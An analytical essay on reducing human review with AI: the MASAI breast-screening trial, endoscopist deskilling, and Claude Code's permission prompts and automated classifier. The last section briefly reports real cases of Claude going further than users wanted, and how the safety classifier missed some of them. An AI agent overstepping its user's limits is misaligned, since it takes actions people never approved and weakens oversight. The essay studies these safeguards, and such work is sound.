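Breast-screening programmes can count the errors that escape review, which Uber and Boeing could not do after they cut theirs. A cancer that radiologists miss usually grows until the woman notices a symptom, and a cancer registry then records the diagnosis. A Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), used this kind of count to test a 44% cut in radiologists' reading. With AI support, radiologists found more cancers at screening, and the number found afterwards did not rise. Of all the cases considered here, MASAI gives the strongest evidence that an organisation can cut human review and still catch more errors.

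### Double reading and the trial's procedure

Double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, is standard in European programmes. Doubtful cases go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening…* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the trial's first report, cites a meta-analysis which found that double reading detects about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double reading detects about five per 1,000 in all, so the second reading adds fairly little for twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

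Half of the women in MASAI had standard double reading. For the other half, an AI system called Transpara first scored the cancer risk of each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. On scans scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas. Readers could see the risk score from the start, but they read each scan once without the marks before switching them on. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. When the software failed to score a scan, the woman had standard double reading.

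A computer assigned the women to two groups at random, and the radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read. Two random groups of 53,000 women should have about the same number of cancers, so a large difference in the number that screening finds probably comes from how the scans were read.

### What the trial found

The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening…* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double…* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, Lancet, January 2026) reported the main result, which concerned interval cancers. These are cancers that screening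 did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
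| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of these cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the readers correctly cleared. Radiologists in the AI-supported group found 76 more cancers, an increase of 29%, with seven more false alarms. This was a better balance of detections and false alarms than in some of the airport-style experiments.

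### What a non-inferiority test establishes

MASAI's main test was whether AI-supported reading was better than double reading or acceptably close to it. The researchers weighed the risk against the reading saved and decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers. At the double-reading group's rate, that increase would mean one extra interval cancer for about every 2,800 women. This non-inferiority test succeeds if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI-supported rate to the double-reading rate is below 1.2.

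The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the test narrowly succeeded. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Because that range includes no difference, the 12% reduction does not prove that AI-supported reading is superior. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls the reduction nonsignificant, but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents it as an established effect.

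An 80% chance of detecting a difference this small would require a much larger trial, with about 570,000 women per group according to the earlier formula for seeded tests. There were 43 aggressive interval cancers with AI and 59 without. A simple calculation puts the 95% interval for the ratio of these counts at roughly 0.49 to 1.08, which also includes 1, meaning no difference.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031) but hard to interpret. The AI-supported group had 420 cancers in total and the double-reading group had 355, a gap that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the other 65 would probably have surfaced at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused harm, but all 65 count as successes in the sensitivity figure. If both groups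 had 355 cancers that were due to surface within two years, AI-supported reading caught 273 of them, or 77%, compared with 74% for double reading. This smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

The value of finding the extra cancers depends partly on their type. Hernström and colleagues counted 58 more invasive tumours of 20 mm or less in the AI-supported group, and 23 more cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. None of the increase in the most common type of these early cancers was low-grade, which is reassuring because low-grade ones are the most likely to be harmless. Among invasive cancers, however, the least aggressive grade increased most, from 67 to 100. The next screening round should help show whether the extra detection was worthwhile, because finding cancers earlier should leave fewer advanced ones to find in that round.

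### Why dropping most second readings did little harm

A person still read every scan, and MASAI kept the second reader for the scans most likely to show cancer, whereas Uber had removed the second operator from every mile. Lång and colleagues broke down the first 40,000 or so women in the AI-supported group by score. (The software did not score 306 of them.)

| AI score | Readers | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
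|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |

The scans that scored 10 were 7% of the total but contained 85% of the cancers that readers found. These figures exclude cancers the readers missed, so they cannot show on their own how many more a second reader would have found in the lower-scoring scans.

An older Norwegian study, *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, gives a rough idea of how many cancers would be missed if low-risk scans had only one reader. Of 949 cancers found by double reading, 69 had an AI score below 10, and only one of the two radiologists had flagged 21 of those. A lone reader would have missed about half of the 21, or 1% of all the cancers found. If a programme instead dropped 92% of its second readings at random, the meta-analysis implies a loss of about 0.4 cancers per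 1,000 women, or 8% of the cancers double reading finds. Choosing which second readings to drop by risk would thus avoid most of that loss.

Interval cancers then provided a check that, unlike Boeing's defect counts, did not depend on the reviewers' own records. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour, another doctor can still diagnose it later. The count is also evidence about omission errors. Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias because false positives had not increased, but false positives reveal only cases where readers wrongly followed a warning. If readers had missed tumours because they read low-scoring scans less carefully, those tumours would have appeared later as interval cancers.

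The check is slow and imprecise, though. Screening for the trial ended in December 2022, and the main result came out three years later, based on only 175 interval cancers. No reader could have caught some of these. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that an interval cancer may have grown quickly after the scan or been undetectable on a mammogram. In retrospective studies, only 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. If better reading could have found only those, it could have cut the total by at most 20% to 30%, so a true reduction of 12% would be a large part of what was possible.

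The researchers also had faster checks. They monitored the recall rate throughout, since a fall could mean that readers were missing cancers, and they planned to check detection after 80,000 women had enrolled. They could halt the trial if AI-supported screening found only three cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual five, but it found 6.1. That limit was loose, because detection could have fallen by more than a third without reaching it. The check also came after 40,000 women had already had AI-supported screening.

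### Separating the triage from the marks

Sorting scans by risk, or triage, reduces the number of readings, but removing a second reader does not directly find any cancers. The 29% gain more likely came from the risk scores and marks that the software showed the readers. MASAI had no group with triage but without the scores and marks, so it cannot measure the effect of triage separately from theirs.

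The software's risk scores may have mattered as much as its marks. Lång and colleagues deliberately told readers each scan's risk, hoping they would miss fewer cancers in high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones. Among scans that scored 10, one in 14 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 200 under ordinary double reading. This higher rate should reduce readers' tendency to miss rare targets. The readers still used their own judgment, and recalled only 39% of the women the software placed in the top 1% for risk.

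Studies of other arrangements also suggest that the information increased detection. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study in which two radiologists read every scan with AI support, so there was no triage. For mammograms, detection was 8.1 per 1,000 women, up from 5.7 among matched earlier patients. MASAI found a similar increase in the same age group. In two other studies, from Sweden and Hungary, one reader with AI found only 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading. In the Swedish study, radiologists saw the AI's findings only at the consensus meeting. Different software could also explain the smaller gains.

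Norway may provide a better comparison. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes two randomised trials that use Transpara for triage. The first is planned for about 140,000 women and hides the AI results from radiologists until the consensus meeting. The second is planned for about 40,000 and shows the results during the first reading. The comparison will be imperfect because medium-risk scans get two readers in the first trial but only one in the second. According to Veeva's *Artificial intelligence in mammography screening in Norway*, readers in the first trial do not know whether a colleague will read the same scan. This should prevent them from depending on a second check, as Boeing complained its mechanics did.

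### How far the results extend

Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, praised the trial in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves…* (2026), but noted that it covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine. Radiologists with moderate to high experience at a single hospital unit did all the reading, and follow-up lasted two years. Standard double reading in that country is also weaker than Norway's in one respect, because the second reader can see the first reader's assessment. AI-supported reading might compare less well with independent double reading.

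A software update can change which scans get a second reader, even if the procedure stays the same. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer of two versions of a model gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, which looks like an improvement. Local conditions matter too. When British screening services tried out Google's system, researchers had to adjust its threshold because the new scans differed from the earlier ones, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. In MASAI, each score was meant to cover about a tenth of scans, but 21% scored 1 and only 7% scored 10.

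The trial also provides little evidence about how readers' habits change over the years. Recruitment lasted 20 months, and because of the die, radiologists read without AI in roughly half of their sessions. They kept practising unaided reading, so MASAI cannot show what happens to people who always have the software. Researchers have since studied that question in colonoscopy.

The advantage of AI-supported reading may have grown even within those 20 months. It found 20% more cancers than double reading among the first 80,000 women and nearly 60% more among the remaining 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to use the system and perhaps trusted it more, although the difference could be chance. Growing trust may have helped readers act on good warnings, but it could also lead them to look less carefully at a scan that scores 2. Lång and colleagues warned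 that evidence of the system's safety might encourage too much reliance on it. Programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, so they will need to track interval cancers for longer than the trial did.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

Most of the new projects keep one person on every scan. BreastScreen NSW, in Australia, is replacing one of the two initial readers with software for women's first screening, according to Rough's *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage* (2026). A British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing software as the second reader, according to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026).

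The MASAI figures show why programmes might want to go further and leave the lowest-scoring scans unread. Among the women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists recalled 259 and found six cancers. If nobody had read those scans, the radiologists would have done about two-thirds fewer readings and 253 women would have avoided an unnecessary recall, but screening would have missed the six cancers. A programme would also need another way to act on symptoms, since about a quarter of the recalls among scans scoring 1 to 9 happened because the woman had reported a symptom such as a lump.

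In a trial in Córdoba, Spain, AI classified low-risk scans as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that, among 31,301 women, this strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or roughly seven extra recalls for each extra cancer, compared with about one in MASAI. Detection rose with standard mammograms but did not clearly change with three-dimensional ones.

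ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* explains that every scan in Córdoba also had standard double reading, so no woman depended on the software alone. ScreenPoint makes Transpara, the system used in both this trial and MASAI. Double reading also let the researchers compare both strategies on the same scans, but a programme that kept it for every scan would not reduce radiologists' workload. According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, the researchers say a programme would first need automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance.

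Spot checks by radiologists would add little to that surveillance. At the rate in MASAI, a random sample of 10,000 low-scoring scans would contain about two cancers that a reader would find. Most of the evidence would have to come from interval cancers, which would also be hard to interpret. In the older Norwegian study, 36% of interval cancers had scores of 1 to 7 even though two radiologists had read every scan. A programme would therefore need to know its usual number of such low-scoring cancers to recognise an increase.

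## Colonoscopy without AI after months of using it

When software fails, or an organisation restores full human review after a run of errors, reviewers have to find faults without help. Bainbridge argued that their skills would have faded, a loss researchers now call deskilling. The most direct evidence of this from everyday work comes from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video live and draw a box around anything that resembles a polyp.

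### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The trial switched the software on for some dates and off for others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the software. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 28 years.

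The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

| | Before AI, unaided | After AI, unaided | After AI, aided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved.

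The last column is harder to explain by deskilling alone. In a randomised trial, the same software had raised detection by about a fifth. If neither the patients nor the doctors had changed, the detection rate with AI should have been around 34%, but it was below the old rate without AI. Either the doctors were doing worse even with the software, or fewer of the new patients had adenomas.

### Other explanations for the fall

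Like a factory's observed fault rate, the detection rate depends on both how many patients have adenomas and how often doctors find them. Suppose 40% of patients had adenomas at first. The Polish result would then occur if the doctors' catch rate fell from 71% to 56%, or if it stayed at 71% and the share of patients with adenomas fell to about 32%. The study had no independent count of adenomas to distinguish these two explanations.

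Whether a patient was examined without AI depended on the date, not on the doctor's choice. But the later group had more men, which should have raised the detection rate, and a median age of 59 instead of 62, which should have lowered it. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so even a ten-point drop in the share of older patients would lower the overall rate by only about two points. Age and sex therefore explain little of the fall. The reason for the examination could matter more, but it was unknown for more than a third of patients.

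A bigger problem is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to examine patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the data rose from 795 to 1,382. If those patients had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture, detection rates would have fallen both with and without AI. The doctors may also have hurried, although their total workload may not have grown much, since they were no longer doing screening examinations.

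Tiredness alone seems an unlikely cause. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* reports that unaided detection rates at a Montreal hospital were 39% in a doctor's first three procedures of the day and 41% in later ones. (With AI, the rate fell from 50% to 40%.) But a busy doctor can also shorten each examination, and the Polish study did not record withdrawal time, the time spent inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out.

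The two centres with the highest starting rates fell most, by 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, where unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That might explain the differences between centres, but it explains the overall fall less well, because the study did not select the best performers. The fall was also concentrated among a few endoscopists. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women had kept their old rate, the overall fall would have been about two-thirds smaller. A local change at one centre could produce this pattern, though the groups are too small to tell.

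*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of evidence on AI and human judgment, lists another published objection, that two secondary measures did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds. Adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, the same proportion as the main result. Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy stayed at about 0.06, but the doctors found only about 50 of these before they started using AI and 40 afterward, too few to rule out a decline of a fifth.

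### The letters and the authors' reply

The journal published three letters about the study in December 2025. In one, which has the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who have reliable help may move their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They called this "skill reallocation" and considered it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when AI is unavailable or wrong. They recommended measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular work or simulation without it.

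Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried more about trainees, who might learn to look for the software's marks instead of polyps. They also pointed to serrated polyps, which the Polish detection rate mostly left out. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors agreed that the decline could be larger for these polyps because finding them takes more mental effort. They described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions, and called for trials that control for changes over time.

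The reply also raised a problem for the many AI trials that compare aided and unaided work by the same doctors. If using AI makes their unaided work worse, the comparison exaggerates AI's benefit. In the Polish data, detection with AI was about three percentage points higher than in unaided examinations from the same months, but three points lower than before the software arrived. The MASAI mammography trial could have had this problem too, but its double-reading group found cancers at the usual rate, so a large effect there is unlikely.

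### Later studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of 13 endoscopists at three clinics. The analysis covered 5,013 colonoscopies performed before the doctors had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

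| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did clearly better or worse afterwards than before. After adjustment, the inexperienced group's odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI, though three of those doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors had an odds ratio of 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end of that interval would mean a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial doesn't rule out a decline nearly as large as Poland's.

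The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors switched back and forth between aided and unaided days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear after the software is removed. Their measure also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would not detect a decline limited to those.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish arrangement. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at Showa University Northern Yokohama Hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms. It matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number of similar patients examined without it. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving in the rooms without AI, and those who started lower showed no significant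 change.

Three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary experience, which could hide a modest loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, also notes that the study covered one hospital, excluded beginners and had developers of the software on its team. But the editorial wrongly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all the doctors in that study were highly experienced.

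A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found large adenomas and cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, where the cancer rate was more than double. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But experienced doctors using AI seem unlikely to have missed half of the cancers, which are usually much easier to see than small polyps. Differences between the patients in the two sets of rooms seem at least as likely an explanation, and they would also weaken the study's reassuring result.

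The largest study measured the overall effect of having AI available. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly selected US veterans' facilities that received AI devices with 97 that did not. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. A hospital could therefore gain from AI even if its doctors became somewhat worse without it, but the study did not determine whether they did.

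### Experiments that take the AI away

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of changing patients because researchers can give everyone the same tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, and some participants had a chatbot that would give full answers on request. The researchers then removed the chatbot and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

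| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass that test by copying the chatbot's answers. The second experiment tested people before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment was also too small to rule out chance.

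In each experiment, extra skipping could account for about half of the gap in solved problems, if people would otherwise have solved the ones they skipped. The other half consists of wrong answers, which might come from less practice or from careless work. In the second experiment, people who said they mainly asked the chatbot for answers went on to solve 65% of problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between the two groups could explain this. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts.

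Slower learning is another possibility. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a 20-minute period in which some could get a correct hint for a few points and others could get one for more points. Afterwards, all groups were equally accurate, but people offered hints for a few points took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those who had never had AI and 87 for those whose hints required more points. The number of hints people requested did not predict their gains in ability once the analysis accounted for starting ability and time spent working alone. People who spent more time working alone tended to gain more.

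Something similar may happen to people who are learning a profession. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers, in which those with AI help were weaker at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, all skills they would need to review an AI system's code. But learning less is different from losing a skill, so the result is only weak evidence about doctors with decades of practice.

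### Lost skill or lower effort

An endoscopist who has lost skill misses polyps even when looking carefully. One who makes less effort could still find them, but inspects less of the bowel, finishes sooner or waits for the AI to mark polyps even though it is off. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards reduced effort as the explanation, suggesting that reliance on AI makes doctors less motivated, focused and responsible. Both they and Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and others in which doctors' eyes moved less when the AI was on.

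The endoscopists' limited use of AI also makes lost skill less likely. The Polish data contain about 39 AI-aided examinations per endoscopist, plus some among the examinations the study left out. Doctors with 28 years of experience are unlikely to forget what a polyp looks like after so few. Experienced doctors may not rely on AI much even when they have it. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that most late-career endoscopists had stopped using it, while early-career endoscopists often responded to every alert.

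Better studies could separate the explanations. A second doctor could repeat some examinations straight away, which would measure the share of adenomas the first doctor missed, regardless of the mix of patients. Researchers could also test doctors on recorded examinations with known polyps, before they start using AI and again some months later, and ask them to look as carefully as they can. If doctors did as well on the recordings as before but missed more in the clinic, the cause would probably be effort or attention. Shorter scope withdrawal times would support that, as would a quick recovery once doctors stopped using AI. A decline that grew over years of use and took months of practice to reverse would suggest lost skill.

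The value of regular practice without AI depends on whether doctors have lost skill or are making less effort. The Polish doctors already worked without AI in 47% of the later examinations. If their decline was real, that much unaided work did not prevent it, so scheduling more days with the software off might not help. Doctors who are making less effort need a reason to keep looking, such as seeing their own unaided detection rates and withdrawal times. Doctors who have lost skill would need enough unaided cases to rebuild it, with feedback on what they missed. Trainees may need the most unaided work, because they are still learning to find polyps for themselves.

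## Approving the actions of a coding agent

In most of these studies, endoscopists did not choose when the AI was on, whereas people who use a coding agent usually decide how closely to check it. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and takes actions on a computer, such as running commands, editing files and sending data over the network. Some of these actions can do damage before anyone reads the finished code.

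Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked its user to approve each risky step, but in August 2026 Anthropic began to make an automated check the default. Before reducing the role of its human reviewers, Anthropic measured how many errors they caught, which Uber and Boeing had not done. In its experiment, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automated check stopped 89%.

### Permission prompts and how users relax them

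A permission prompt shows the agent's proposed action and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that in Manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer, which can do anything from listing a folder's contents to erasing the folder. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes stopping for approval as a safe default with an obvious drawback, since users can't start a large task and walk away.

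Users can reduce the number of prompts by letting the agent edit files in the project folder freely, clicking "don't ask again" for a kind of command, writing a rule that always allows it, or bypassing the prompts almost entirely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and 62% had either bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed.

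Many always-allow rules permit more than they seem to. A user who always allows Python has in practice allowed almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of actions the user reviews can therefore fall a long way without the user deciding to stop reviewing.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script also authorised whatever code the script contained. Some reports had both problems. The reports all involve harm, so they don't show how often relaxed prompts lead to it.

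### Whether experienced users stop supervising

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people used the company's agents. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

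Anthropic argues that this is a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves each step can correct the agent at the next prompt and has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets it run has to watch and step in when it goes wrong. Surveys suggest that many people do the latter. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, 57% of whom said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 69% of 107 software practitioners said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents.

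The rise in interruptions may be smaller than it looks, however, because experienced users' turns may contain more work. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions, reports about five actions per instruction when the user was a novice at the task and 12 when the user was an expert. If new and experienced users of Claude Code differ by the same amount, experienced users interrupt more per turn but less per action, about once in 133 actions compared with about once in 100 for new users.

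People mostly interrupt coding agents to correct or redirect their work rather than to stop dangerous actions. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. Among developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching an agent is a good way to keep a project on course, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone can react. Irreversible actions seem to be rare, at about 0.8% of the actions Anthropic sampled from other software that uses its models, but approval in advance matters most for them.

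Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each step. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more requests without close review when prompts did appear, and were no more likely to use other safeguards. The change in supervision is probably real, then, but it doesn't replace the review that prompts were supposed to provide.

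### Approval fatigue

People who see the same kind of prompt many times a day may stop reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Users approved 93% of prompts according to that article, and 97% according to the company's August figures.

A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. This suggests that people push back when a decision interests them, but the two rates measure different things, because rejections include plans sent back for changes that may have nothing to do with safety. People also have stronger views about plans. In the study of 400,000 sessions, they made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it.

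Users' own reports are more direct evidence of fatigue. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of practitioners said they had become less careful about prompts over time, a fifth said they approved by default, and fewer than half said they read prompts carefully. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, which is a separate check, 61% told Wu and colleagues that they often approved at least one type of action without close review.

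A history of approvals is a weak reason for a coding agent to stop asking for permission. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness rather than a stable preference. A tool that offered to stop asking after 50 approvals would make the same mistake as a factory inspection plan that counts every missed defect as a good item.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment set up for the study. They knew that they were in a coding study and that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even when approved. This was a seeded test, similar to adding fake weapons to airport X-ray images.

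The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands. Anthropic's classifier, the AI model that does the automated checking, blocked 937 of them. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only 6 that testers refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
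| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both had to approve each command, together they would have stopped

(937 + 6) / 1,053 = 89.6%

compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Human approval on top of the classifier would therefore have added about half a percentage point, at the cost of keeping every prompt. Adding the classifier to human approval would have raised the total from 13.6% to 89.6%.

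People added so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They caught 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If the two had failed independently, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did, so Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio is about 1.1. The difference is modest but unlikely to be chance, and it probably means some commands were harder to recognise as dangerous than others.

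About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop suggests fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who clicked through prompts fastest may also have reached 50 soonest. Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of these approvals, because testers approved five out of six dangerous commands even early on.

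### How far the result extends

The testers had no stake in the code because they were not working on their own projects. A command that would be disastrous on a company's servers may not seem to matter in a test environment, and approving it there is not entirely careless. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. People protecting their own work would probably have caught more than 13.6%, but they would have needed to catch more than six times as many to match the classifier.

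Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and an agent that doesn't stop to ask is more useful to customers. Anthropic recorded the testers' decisions, which helps, but the published result covers only dangerous commands and includes no false-alarm rate. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees.

The main limitation is that all the commands were clearly dangerous. An agent is often more likely to do something that would be fine in one project and harmful in another, such as deleting files that belong to a colleague. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the classifier missed 17% of them. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

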